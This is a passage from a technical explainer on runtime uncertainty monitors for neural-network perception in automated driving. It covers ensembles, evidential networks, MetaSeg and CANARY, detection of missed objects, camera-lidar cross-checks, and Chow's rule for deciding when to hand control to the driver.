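| Mutual information | 0 | 0.63 |

The variation ratio is the share of answers that differ from the overall choice. Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the individual answers. Both are high for the scooter, where the answers conflict, and zero for the silhouette, where every answer is equally unsure. A monitor that uses only these measures would miss the data uncertainty in the silhouette. The average share and its entropy reveal doubt about both images but do not show where that doubt comes from.

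All 20 answers can also be the same wrong label. The networks in an ensemble learned from the same examples, so they may all mislabel an unusual object in the same way. Weiss and Tonella also mention the objection that dropout cannot capture every type of uncertainty.

### One run with an extra output

Evidential networks try to express model uncertainty in a single run. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, describe how they work. For each class k, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k, which is zero or more. The calculation then goes as follows:

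α_k = e_k + 1

S = α_1 + … + α_K

share of class k = α_k / S

The total S shows how much evidence there is overall, which is information that softmax discards. Here are three invented cases.

| Image | Evidence for car, pedestrian, cyclist | S | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear car | 27, 0, 0 | 30 | 93%, 3%, 3% | 0.29 |
| Silhouette at dusk | 0, 40, 40 | 83 | 1%, 49%, 49% | 0.75 |
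| Unfamiliar object | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 |

The values α_k define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how uncertain the shares themselves are. The variance of each share is at most 1/(4(S + 1)), so the standard deviation is at most 25 percentage points for the unfamiliar object and 5.5 for the silhouette. A monitor that used only S would accept the silhouette, because the evidence for it is plentiful, even though it conflicts. Entropy is high in both cases.

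Training rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for the others. However, it does not show the network how to respond to objects missing from the training data, so the network may still output strong evidence for one of its classes when given such an object. Sournac and colleagues acknowledge theoretical work suggesting that the uncertainty values of such networks may not be faithful, but note that these values often rank inputs well in practice.

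Another approach is to train a separate part of the network to estimate how reliable the label is, which Fraunhofer's *How to teach an AI to question itself* calls learned confidence. ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues developed in 2019, trains this part to predict the softmax value of the *correct* class. If the network gives a pedestrian 94% for car and 5% for pedestrian, its confidence is 94%, but the separate part is trained to output 5%. The correct class is unknown at run time, so the separate part has to estimate this value from the image.

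The additional output needs little extra computation because it shares most of the classifier's. It can learn to recognise both ambiguous images and typical mistakes, but it needs mistakes to learn from, and a large network makes few on its training examples. Like the label, it comes from a neural network, so it can be wrong about an unfamiliar object for the same reason.

### Values inside the network

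Each neuron passes on a number called its activation. Some monitors store the activation patterns that the training images produce and check whether a new image produces a similar one. This takes one run of the network and a comparison, which needs an amount of computation that depends on how many patterns the monitor stores. Weiss and Tonella note in their conference paper that such monitors may work well against model uncertainty but cannot help with data uncertainty. For example, a silhouette at dusk can be impossible to classify even if it produces a familiar pattern.

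Related monitors use an autoencoder, a second network trained on the same data to recognise unusual inputs. The autoencoder uses no information from the classifier, so its output cannot reflect whether the classifier handles a particular unusual image well.

A more specific comparison uses the network's features, which are the values it computes just before the raw class scores. ViT-B/16, a medium-sized Vision Transformer, produces 768 features for each image, and these can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space. The monitor measures the distance from a new image to the nearest training images in this space. A large distance suggests model uncertainty, but a small one does not rule out data uncertainty, because an ambiguous image may lie close to examples of two classes.

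*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) shows that an image's distance from the training data can be a poor predictor of errors. On ViT-B/16, the distance to the nearest training images had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, while the highest softmax value reached 0.85. A distance that also accounts for the spread of the training data scored 0.42 on ViT-B/16 but 0.81 on ConvNeXt-B. These distance methods are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, but all of the test images belonged to classes that the networks knew, so an unusual image could still get the right label.

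### No method wins everywhere

Weiss and Tonella compared softmax signals, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of 50 networks in four case studies: handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, European traffic signs, and ImageNet. They also tested Flipout, which approximates a Bayesian network more directly by giving the weights themselves a random component. For ImageNet they used eight ready-made networks, so they could test only softmax signals and dropout. For the other three they trained 246 networks, counting every member of an ensemble separately. They tested each method on both ordinary and artificially corrupted images.

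The table shows accuracy before and after the monitor withheld doubtful outputs. The figures in brackets are the share of inputs the monitor accepted. Weiss and Tonella set the thresholds so that the monitor would wrongly reject about 10% of correctly classified validation images.

| Method and signal | CIFAR-10, ordinary | Traffic signs, ordinary | Digits, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 82% → 89% (83%) | 79% → 96% (74%) | 76% → 96% (49%) |
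| Dropout, variation ratio | 82% → 90% (83%) | 79% → 98% (69%) | 75% → 96% (52%) |
| Ensemble, variation ratio | 86% → 94% (83%) | 81% → 97% (77%) | 74% → 91% (65%) |
| Flipout, variation ratio | 69% → 77% (82%) | 78% → 97% (67%) | 71% → 91% (54%) |

All of the methods raised accuracy on the inputs they kept. On corrupted digits, using the highest softmax value reduced the error rate from 24% to 4%, but only by rejecting half of the images. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, it raised accuracy from 50% to 75% while keeping 54% of the inputs, so a quarter of the accepted labels were still wrong. The outputs a monitor accepts are therefore not necessarily safe, even though Weiss and Tonella advise using one because it always helps.

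One study ranked 15 combinations of method and signal by a single score that combined accuracy on accepted inputs with the share of inputs accepted. Across the three case studies with newly trained networks, ensembles with the variation ratio had the best average rank, 2.8. The highest softmax value had an average rank of 6.2, slightly better than most versions of dropout, which need far more computation to run. But ensembles with mutual information instead of the variation ratio had an average rank of only 7.6, and on handwritten digits the gap between the two highest softmax values ranked above every version of the ensemble.

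It is hard to set a precise threshold for the variation ratio, because 20 answers can only produce values in steps of 5%. Flipout came last, and its training sometimes made no progress. Weiss and Tonella attribute these problems partly to simply replacing the ordinary layers, and do not conclude that Bayesian methods are worse in general. They also found no benefit in raising the dropout rate to create more disagreement. Rates of 20% to 30% worked well, and very high rates made error detection worse.

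Fraunhofer's comparison covers the two methods that Weiss and Tonella left out. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, Henne, Schwaiger and Roscher (2020) compared dropout, ensembles, learned confidence and evidential networks on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and handwritten digits. They counted the errors that remain after the monitor rejects doubtful outputs, and the correct outputs it rejects along with them. Ensembles and learned confidence looked most promising. For CIFAR-10, Fraunhofer suggests ensembles if there is enough computing power and learned confidence otherwise. Results on the other two datasets were less clear, and the ranking also changed with the network design and with differences between training and test data. Fraunhofer concludes that no single method is best for every use.

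Both comparisons used networks that are now old. The corrupted images also keep their original labels, so the results are weak evidence about objects outside the class list. Weiss and Tonella acknowledge that their test conditions may not represent the unexpected inputs a system meets in practice. An engineer can use these studies to choose candidate signals but still has to test them on their own network and images.

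### Combining confidence with distance

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, tries to keep what confidence does well and add information that it ignores. It needs no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. It starts from the way a classifier turns its features into a confidence value. The last layer computes the raw scores z from the features φ(x) of an image x:

z = Wφ(x) + b

W contains the weights and b the constants of that layer. Softmax then converts the scores into shares, and the highest share is the confidence. For any given image, the confidence rises fastest in one direction in the feature space. A small step at a right angle to that direction leaves the confidence practically unchanged, just as walking along a contour line doesn't change one's altitude. In a space with 768 dimensions, 767 independent directions are at right angles to the steepest one.

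Suppose a classifier computes two features from each image, and its car score minus its pedestrian score equals the first feature, so the second feature has no effect. It then labels images with features (2, 0) and (2, 50) both as "car, 88%". If the second feature is close to 0 in all the training pictures of cars, the second image is very unusual, but the classifier's confidence does not show this.

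The direction changes from image to image, so the argument holds only for small steps. It also does not show that the ignored information would help to predict errors. To find out, Shin and Kim tested many ways of measuring distance. A distance to the predicted class, used alone, had an AUROC about 5.6 points higher than a distance to the whole training set (one point is 0.01). When they combined each distance with confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. They explain that a distance to the predicted class mainly measures how clearly the features point to one class, which confidence already reflects. The useful part is what remains after removing the main directions of variation.

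CANARY extracts this remainder in five steps:

1. It collects the features of all training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. It finds the 512 directions in which these features vary most and removes them. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 dimensions.
3. For a new image labelled "car", it measures the distance in these dimensions to the 100th nearest training image of a car. A large distance means that the image is unusual *for a car*.
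4. It converts confidence and distance to the same scale by comparing them with correctly classified validation images. The distance score s_r is the share of those images that lie further away. The confidence score s_m is the share whose confidence is no higher.
5. It combines the two scores, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

combined score = w × ln(s_m) + (1 − w) × ln(s_r)

Shin and Kim choose w separately for each network, using undamaged validation images. The chosen value was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, an older type of network whose confidence ranks errors less well.

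The weight w strongly affects how far unusual features lower an image's rank. Suppose an image has a confidence score of 0.60 and a distance score of only 0.01, so 99% of the correctly classified images are less unusual. With w = 0.70, CANARY ranks it level with an image that has an ordinary distance score (0.50) and a confidence score of just 0.11. With w = 0.95, the equivalent confidence score is 0.49, so the unusual features lower its rank much less.

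Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 conditions each, for a total of 385 tests. The conditions were 15 kinds of artificial damage to ImageNet pictures at five strengths, a set of photographs that classifiers find especially hard, and a set of drawings and other renditions. They compared CANARY with the highest softmax value and 18 other scores. Their main measure was the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all thresholds, minus the lowest value possible for a network of the same accuracy. On this measure, CANARY matched or beat the highest softmax value in 382 of the 385 tests and was the best of all the methods in 308. On AUROC, it matched or beat the highest softmax value in 379 tests and never trailed it by more than 0.0002.

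Most of the gains were small, as the average AUROC over the 77 conditions shows.

| Network | Weight w | Highest softmax value | CANARY | Nearest training images alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.4939 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.5251 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.6837 |

For ViT-B/16, confidence puts 8,537 of 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer in the correct order, and CANARY puts 8,545. Some gains were larger, such as the rise in AUROC from 0.820 to 0.839 for a network called Swin-B on the drawings and renditions. On the hardest photographs, however, ResNet-50's AUROC rose only from 0.554 to 0.556, which is still close to guessing.

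CANARY helps most when a classifier's confidence ranks its errors poorly. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the last stage of training. The version whose confidence ranked errors less well gained 0.42 points, and the other gained 0.08. An engineer can therefore use ordinary validation images to estimate whether the method is worth adding. It takes little time or memory, with about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card and 0.6 gigabytes of stored features for ViT-B/16.

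All but ten of the 382 conditions are variations of the same 15 kinds of damage on five networks, so the evidence is less broad than it looks. The results do show that CANARY rarely makes ranking worse, which matters for a monitor already in use. The comparison did not include ensembles or dropout, so it does not show whether CANARY could replace them. The main test also did not include objects outside the class list. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class in every respect that the distance measures.

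The other scores in the test show again that detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors are different tasks. Liu and colleagues proposed using the overall height of the raw scores to detect unfamiliar inputs, but at predicting errors it had an AUROC of only 0.77 on ViT-B/16. Shin and Kim also cite Jaeger and colleagues' evaluation as evidence that no other score based on the raw class scores consistently beats the highest softmax value.

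### Deliberate manipulation

People can also cause errors on purpose by changing an image too slightly for a human to notice. The network may then give a wrong label with high confidence, and a monitor that relies on confidence will accept it. The usual defence is adversarial training, which includes such images in training. It makes wrong labels less common, but Sournac and colleagues found that it does not reliably make the remaining errors easier to detect.

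They compared six existing versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two network designs and four ways of varying the training images. They then developed their own version, EV-AT, which uses an evidential network. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over original and manipulated images. The last column shows how often an output is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better.

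| Training method | Accuracy | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 68.05% | 7.85 |
| IKL-AT | 69.90% | 8.00 |
| TRADES-AWP | 70.29% | 7.68 |
| EV-AT | 71.84% | 6.52 |

IKL-AT made fewer errors than standard adversarial training but had a worse score for accepted errors, so its uncertainty values must have ranked the outputs less well. Poor ranking can sharply reduce the share of outputs a system can keep. In one test on manipulated images with a risk limit of 5%, three of the existing methods could keep only 18% to 26% of their outputs.

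EV-AT penalizes any difference, measured in ln(α_k), between the evidence for an original image and that for its manipulated copy. If none of these logarithms changes by more than ρ, no class share can change by more than a factor of exp(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, for example, a share of 50% stays between 41% and 61%. Training makes large changes less likely but does not guarantee such a limit for every image.

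The evidential output alone offers no protection. Without the penalty, average accuracy in one test fell from 71.5% to 20.1%. Replacing the evidential loss with ordinary cross-entropy had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy to 69.6% and raising the score for accepted errors from 6.7 to 7.9. With the simplest variation of the training images, the full EV-AT method correctly labelled 88% of the original CIFAR-10 images but only 55% of the manipulated ones. Sournac and colleagues have not yet tested EV-AT on larger datasets or on object detectors.

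## How can a detector notice objects it has invented or missed?

A network can identify most objects in a street image correctly while inventing one and missing another. A single reliability score for the whole image does not show which object to distrust, so some monitors check each object separately. This works fairly well for invented objects, but missed objects are harder to monitor because they do not appear in the network's output.

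### Counting errors object by object

Much of this work uses semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or human to every pixel. The network computes softmax values for each pixel, as a classifier does for a whole image. Adjoining pixels of the same class form a segment, which counts as one object, so two pedestrians side by side may be counted as one.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted segment fits the real object that a human annotator has marked:

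IoU = pixels in both / pixels in at least one of the two

If a predicted car covers 100 pixels, the real car covers 120 and they share 80, the IoU is 80/140, or 57%. A detector may split a car behind a lamp post into two segments, each of which has a low IoU even though together they fit the car well. An adjusted IoU therefore ignores the parts of the real object that other segments of the same class cover.

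Rottmann and colleagues define a false positive, or invented object, as a predicted segment that shares no pixel with a real object of its class. They define a false negative, or missed object, as a real object that shares no pixel with a predicted segment of its class. A pedestrian labelled "car" therefore counts as both an invented car and a missed pedestrian. The definitions are lenient, because a single correct pixel is enough for a pedestrian to count as found.

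When a network predicts a pedestrian who isn't there, a monitor can examine the predicted segment's size, shape and softmax values. But the network labels a missed pedestrian's pixels "road" or "building", usually within a large segment that is otherwise correct.

### How MetaSeg checks each segment

Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, developed a monitor for invented objects called MetaSeg. It works in four steps:

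1. For each pixel, it calculates the entropy of the softmax values and the gap between the two highest values. This produces two maps of the image that show where the network is unsure.
2. It averages each map over every predicted segment, and also over the segment's interior and boundary separately. Pixels along an edge are often doubtful even when the objects on both sides are real.
3. It measures each segment's size and shape, including the number of pixels divided by the number of boundary pixels. This ratio is 5.3 for a square of 20 by 20 pixels but only 2.0 for a strip of 4 by 100. Thin and ragged segments have low ratios.
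4. It passes 15 such measurements, along with the segment's average softmax values, to a second model. One version of this model estimates the probability that the segment is invented, and another estimates its IoU.

The second model computes a weighted sum of the measurements, and the first version converts that sum into a probability. Engineers fit the weights using annotated images. At run time, MetaSeg needs only the network's output from a single run.

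Rottmann and colleagues tested MetaSeg on 500 annotated street images from the Cityscapes collection. They used two versions of a segmentation network, an accurate one (Xception65) and a faster one for mobile devices (MobileNetV2). They repeatedly split the data in half, fitted MetaSeg's second model on one half and tested it on the other.

| | Xception65 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted segments | 45,194 | 42,261 |
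| Invented segments | 11,331 (25%) | 17,671 (42%) |
| Accuracy if every segment counts as real | 74.9% | 58.2% |
| Accuracy with entropy alone | 76.3% | 68.6% |
| Accuracy with MetaSeg | 81.9% | 78.9% |
| AUROC with entropy alone | 0.779 | 0.767 |
| AUROC with MetaSeg | 0.877 | 0.868 |
| Invented segments caught | 6,851 (60%) | 14,976 (85%) |

The combined measurements rank segments much better than entropy alone. For Xception65, however, accuracy is only seven percentage points higher than if the monitor accepted every segment. The IoU estimates for that network are typically off by 0.18, compared with 0.26 using entropy alone, so a segment with an estimated IoU of 0.6 could easily have a true IoU of 0.45 or 0.75.

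### What these error rates would mean for a handover

With Xception65, MetaSeg missed 4,480 invented segments. Its accuracy implies that it also flagged about 3,700 real ones as invented. On average, it flags 21 segments per image, seven of which are real, and misses nine invented ones. If every flag triggered a takeover request, the car would ask the driver to take over at almost every image.

Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. Ignoring segments that don't matter for driving, such as an invented patch of vegetation beside the road, would help more. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* similarly counts a missed object as hazardous only inside a region of interest. Deleting every flagged object would be dangerous, because some of the 3,700 real segments could be people. It would be safer to have the car drive more cautiously after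 a flag until later images show whether the object is real.

A system can also monitor the image as a whole and respond in stages. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) averages the disagreement between dropout runs over all pixels. To save computation, it spreads the runs over consecutive images instead of repeating them on each one. It proposes separate thresholds for notifying the system, slowing the car and switching to a safe state. The average is meant to show that the car has entered conditions the network was not trained for, such as night or snow, but a single invented pedestrian would hardly change it.

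### Using video and lidar

A segment that flickers on and off in a video is suspicious. In their 2019 overview, Rottmann and colleagues describe an extension of MetaSeg that follows each segment from image to image. It shifts each segment to its expected new position, then matches segments by their overlap. The second model receives measurements from the current image and up to ten earlier ones.

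The test used 29 street videos from the KITTI collection, with about 12,000 images, of which only 142 had annotations. The AUROC reached 0.887, about five points higher than with the original single-image method on the same data. However, the new method also used a more powerful second model, which combines many small decision trees and benefited little from the extra images. Most of the gain may therefore come from this model and not from the video.

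Annotations are expensive, so they also trained the monitor for MobileNetV2 on the output of Xception65 instead. Trained only on these substitute labels, the monitor still reached an AUROC of 0.864.

In *False Positive Detection and Prediction Quality Estimation for LiDAR Point Cloud Segmentation* (2021), Colling, Rottmann and colleagues adapted MetaSeg to lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They projected each scan onto a flat image and added measurements such as distance and reflection strength. Across three networks and two collections of scans, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.91. On one collection, nuScenes, accuracy was 91.0%, but accepting every segment would have given 89.9%.

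For one of these networks, adding uncertainty values from Monte Carlo dropout raised the AUROC only from 0.9116 to 0.9117, so the repeated runs contributed almost nothing beyond what a single run provided. None of these extensions looks for missed objects.

### Recovering missed people by changing the rule

A segmentation network computes softmax values for every pixel, including the pixels of a pedestrian it misses. It may give one of those pixels 80% for road and 10% for human, and the usual rule of choosing the class with the highest value then outputs "road". If this happens at every pixel of the pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the output.

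*MetaFusion* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a different rule to recover people the network would otherwise miss. It divides each class's softmax value by how often that class appears at that position in the training images, then picks the class with the highest result. Suppose the softmax values are 0.8 for road and 0.1 for human, at a position that shows road in 70% of the training images and a human in 1%. Dividing gives about 1.1 for road (0.8/0.7) and 10 for human (0.1/0.01), so the output is "human".

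This has the same effect as giving more weight to errors on rare classes. Rottmann and colleagues see it as a way to avoid the ethical problem of explicitly choosing how much weight each kind of mistake should get. But the rule still weights mistakes implicitly, by how rare a class is rather than by how much harm a mistake would do. Walls and fences take up about as few pixels as pedestrians in Cityscapes, so Chan and colleagues had to group the classes into eight broad categories before the rule gave people priority.

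The new rule produces many false alarms, which MetaFusion filters with a second model similar to MetaSeg's. The filter applies only to new human segments that don't touch any human segment from the usual rule. If it classifies a segment as invented, its pixels revert to the labels from the usual rule. The table gives the counts for the same 500 Cityscapes images.

| Network and rule | Missed person segments | False person segments | Extra false segments per recovered one |
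|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, usual rule | 839 | 865 | – |
| MobileNetV2, new rule | 476 | 4,885 | 11.1 |
| MobileNetV2, new rule and filter | 553 | 1,606 | 2.6 |
| Xception65, usual rule | 679 | 774 | – |
| Xception65, new rule | 421 | 3,003 | 8.6 |
| Xception65, new rule and filter | 508 | 1,272 | 2.9 |

For MobileNetV2, the filter keeps 286 of the 363 recovered segments and removes more than four-fifths of the added false ones. A milder version of the rule recovers fewer people, leaving 611 missed, but adds only 1.7 false segments for each one recovered.

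The filter relies most on whether a segment borders a bicycle, which is good evidence for a cyclist but doesn't help with a pedestrian walking alone. The method still misses two-thirds of the segments that MobileNetV2 missed without it. It depends on the network giving the human class a noticeable share of the probability, and Chan and colleagues found that it helped less with Xception65, whose softmax values are more confident. If the network assigns almost all the probability to road where there is a pedestrian, no reasonable weighting will recover that pedestrian.

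The new rule can also serve as a warning without changing the output. Where the two rules disagree, the network may have missed a person, so the car could slow down or wait for a clearer image.

### Newer monitors for missed objects

When an object detector misses something, it may produce no output values to reweight. Three monitors from 2026 therefore use the detector's internal values. A second model learns from images or scans with known misses, then estimates whether the detector has missed anything in the current image or scan. An alarm does not show where the missed object is.

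The monitor in *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) averages the internal values of a camera detector at four depths, and a small network learns how much weight to give each depth. Keser and Knoll tested it with two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger and more varied collection of driving images. It ranked images better than monitors that used only the detector's confidence or its last layer. In one test, though, it failed to flag 21% of the images in which the detector had missed an object, compared with 6% for two simpler monitors at the thresholds used. Some of its apparent false alarms came from gaps in the annotations.

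In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) add a second vision model, DINO, which learned general visual features from unlabeled images. Their monitor, KGFP, converts the detector's internal values into one list of 64 numbers and DINO's output into another. It learns to make the two lists point in similar directions when the detector finds every person and in different directions when it misses one. A large angle between them triggers an alarm.

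On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people. With KGFP's threshold set to reject 5% of the images in which the detector missed no one, the detector found 84.5% of people in the images that KGFP accepted. The share rises because KGFP withholds images in which the detector does badly, not because it finds any additional people.

The improvement was much smaller in rain, snow and fog, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six sets of unusual images, mostly drawings and other artwork, the share rose from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. These results contradict Zimmermann and colleagues' own conclusion, which says that KGFP reaches 85% on unusual images too. The team has not measured the delay that running DINO would add.

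Yatbaz and colleagues monitor a lidar detector with TRIM, which summarises the detector's internal values over four scans covering 1.5 seconds. TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 when using a single scan. Using the detector's highest confidence score instead did worse than guessing, probably because scans with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which raises the top score.

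| Monitor | Test data | AUROC | AUROC using only confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | COCO photographs | 0.929 | Not reported |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Unusual images | 0.803 | Not reported |
| Keser and Knoll, DETR | KITTI | 0.912 | 0.854 |
| Keser and Knoll, Faster R-CNN | KITTI | 0.842 | 0.735 |
| Keser and Knoll, DETR | BDD100K | 0.805 | 0.798 |
| Keser and Knoll, Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 0.716 | 0.701 |
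| Yatbaz and colleagues | nuScenes lidar scans | 0.704 | 0.436 |

The rows use different data and define a miss differently, so they cannot be ranked against each other. The two camera monitors count an object as found only if the IoU is at least 0.5, while TRIM allows a position error of up to three metres. The best values are higher than MetaSeg's 0.88, but this does not show progress because MetaSeg addresses a different problem, checking for invented objects. On the more varied driving images, the gain over using confidence alone was only one or two points.

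An AUROC of about 0.7 leads to a great many false alarms, as these results for TRIM show.

| Scans with a miss that TRIM flags | Scans without a miss that it also flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

TRIM would have to raise an alarm on about 79% of all scans to catch 95% of those in which the detector missed an object, so Yatbaz and colleagues present it as one signal to combine with others rather than as a standalone alarm.

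### What a second sensor adds

All of these monitors use the same image or scan as the detector. If a pedestrian in dark clothing barely shows up in a camera image, the detector's internal values may contain no trace of that person. DINO interprets the image differently but receives no more information about the scene. A lidar scan is a separate measurement, and its pulses may reflect back from the pedestrian even in the dark.

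*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that compares camera detections with lidar points from the same moment. It looks for two kinds of disagreement:

- A detected object has too few lidar points to support it, which suggests that the detector may have invented it.
- A cluster of lidar points above the ground matches no detected object, which suggests that the detector may have missed something.

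When the detector misses an object, the monitor can still inspect the unexplained cluster and its position. The cluster does not need a class, so it can also reveal objects that are not on the detector's list of classes, such as a fallen tree.

A disagreement alone does not show which sensor is right. *AutoAgent0* treats it as a reason to inspect further, and does not count invalid lidar data as evidence that an object is absent. The system can optionally send the camera image, with the position marked, to a model that interprets images and text. That model can remove an object from the list, but its decision lasts only until a set time has passed or the sensors agree again.

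The comparison introduces its own errors. *HALO* (2025), which describes a safety design for autonomous racing cars, explains that if the threshold for lidar clusters is too low, stray points from the ground become obstacles that do not exist, and if it is too high, the system may overlook a real vehicle. The design also includes radar, which can detect obstacles beyond the lidar's range.

The sensors must also be precisely aligned. If one is turned by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears to shift by almost 90 centimetres, so the lidar points from a pedestrian may end up beside the camera's box. The system could then report both an invented pedestrian and a missed one. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) therefore proposes monitoring the alignment while the car is in use.

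A second sensor helps only to the extent that the two fail on different objects. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss only 0.25% of pedestrians. But if 2% of pedestrians are hidden behind parked vans, both sensors miss at least those 2%, and no disagreement reveals the error. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures disagreement between two detectors for each object and relates it to the object's attributes, which can show where a second sensor is most useful. A car with only cameras cannot check them against lidar, which matters particularly in fog and glare.

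## When should the system stop trusting the network?

A monitor produces a score, and an engineer has to set the threshold at which the system stops using the network's output and hands control to the driver. A strict threshold catches more errors but interrupts the driver more often when nothing is wrong. The best setting depends on how much worse an error is than a handover, and on how well the driver can take over.

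### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the standard answer in 1957 for machines that read characters. Suppose an error costs 100, a handover costs 1 and a correct output costs nothing. The unit doesn't matter, only the ratio. If the output has a probability p of being right, using it costs (1 − p) × 100 on average, while handing over costs 1. The system should therefore keep the output only if

(1 − p) × 100 < 1, which means p > 0.99

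Suppose a wrong output causes a loss of 100, a handover causes a loss of 1, and p is the probability that the output is correct. At p = 98%, keeping the output causes an average loss of 2, twice that of a handover, so the system should hand over. In general, if an error causes a loss of L and a handover causes a loss of c, the system should hand over when p is below 1 − c/L. This rule minimizes the average loss because it picks the option with the lower expected loss for every input. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that a rule based on the ratio between two probability distributions can reproduce the same decisions.

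The system only needs to determine whether the probability p is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether p is above 88% or above 96%.

Chow's rule also works when some errors are worse than others. The system calculates the expected loss of each possible label and hands over if the lowest exceeds the loss assigned to a handover. In the earlier example, with shares of 94% for car, 5% for pedestrian and 2% for cyclist, answering "car" has an expected loss of 0.06 if every mistake has a loss of 1. If a handover has a loss of 0.5, the system keeps the label. If the loss for missing a pedestrian rises to 30, the lowest expected loss is 0.95, for answering "pedestrian", so the system should hand over.

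### Allowing for a human who sometimes fails

So far the human always copes. Suppose instead that the driver fails in 5% of handovers, and that each failure costs 100, the same as an error by the network. A handover then costs 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 on average, and the threshold falls from 99% to 94%. For a driver who fails with probability q, it is

threshold = 1 − c/L − q

The network can be slightly less reliable than the human it would hand over to, because the handover itself causes some trouble. An output that is 96% likely to be right isn't good enough if the driver never fails, but it is better than handing over to a driver who fails 5% of the time.

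The driver's probability of failure also changes from moment to moment. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejecting an output depends on the input. If a driver failed in 1% of handovers on an empty road and 20% in dense traffic, the thresholds would be 98% and 79%. If a driver failed 70% of the time, the threshold would be 29%. With three classes, the highest share is always at least a third, so the system would never hand over to this driver and would need a different fallback.

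These thresholds apply to the true probability that the output is right, which is unknown. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that these probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. If an overconfident network assigns 99% confidence to outputs that are right only 95% of the time, using each one costs 5 on average, not 1. An engineer who sets the threshold from costs alone therefore needs a well-calibrated score. The engineer can instead try many thresholds on labelled images and choose the one with the lowest total cost. The score then only has to rank the outputs well, but the labelled images have to resemble the ones the car will encounter.

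### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe the effect of a threshold. Coverage is the share of outputs the system keeps, and selective risk is the average loss on those outputs. If all errors count equally, selective risk is the error rate on the kept outputs. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, define the task as minimizing selective risk while keeping coverage at or above a required minimum.

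Take an invented case of 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong.

| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8,900 | 600 | 9,500 |
| Wrong | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Coverage is 90%, and selective risk is 100/9,000, or 1.1%, compared with an error rate of 5% without the monitor. But the monitor hands 1,000 cases to a human, 600 of them unnecessarily.

Henne and colleagues at Fraunhofer use two related measures that divide by all outputs instead of only the kept ones. The remaining error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong but kept, here 1%. The remaining accuracy rate is the share that are right and kept, here 89%. The two add up to the coverage. A monitor that rejected every output would have a remaining error rate of zero but also a remaining accuracy rate of zero, so neither number is meaningful alone. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous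 Systems* (2021) suggests that they roughly correspond to the network's safety and effectiveness.

On handwritten digits, Henne and colleagues could reduce the remaining error rate from 0.3% to less than 0.1% while losing few correct outputs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that on German traffic signs, some of their methods had a remaining error rate below 0.1% and a remaining accuracy rate above 80%. At just above 80%, a system would still lack a usable correct label for almost one sign in five.

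The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The table extends the invented case to five points on such a curve. Its last two columns give the total cost at the prices used above, first for a driver who always takes over successfully and then for one who fails in 5% of handovers.

| Coverage | Errors kept | Selective risk | Cost, driver never fails | Cost, driver fails 5% |
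|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 5.0% | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 95% | 200 | 2.1% | 20,500 | 23,000 |
| 90% | 100 | 1.1% | 11,000 | 16,000 |
| 80% | 50 | 0.6% | 7,000 | 17,000 |
| 50% | 15 | 0.3% | 6,500 | 31,500 |

Of these options, rejecting half of the outputs has the lowest total cost with the perfect driver, while rejecting only 10% has the lowest with the other driver. For that second driver, rejecting another 1,000 outputs would prevent 50 errors but lead to 50 failed handovers, and the 1,000 handovers would add 1,000 to the total cost. At 90% coverage, the monitor lowers the total cost as long as the driver fails in fewer than 39% of handovers.

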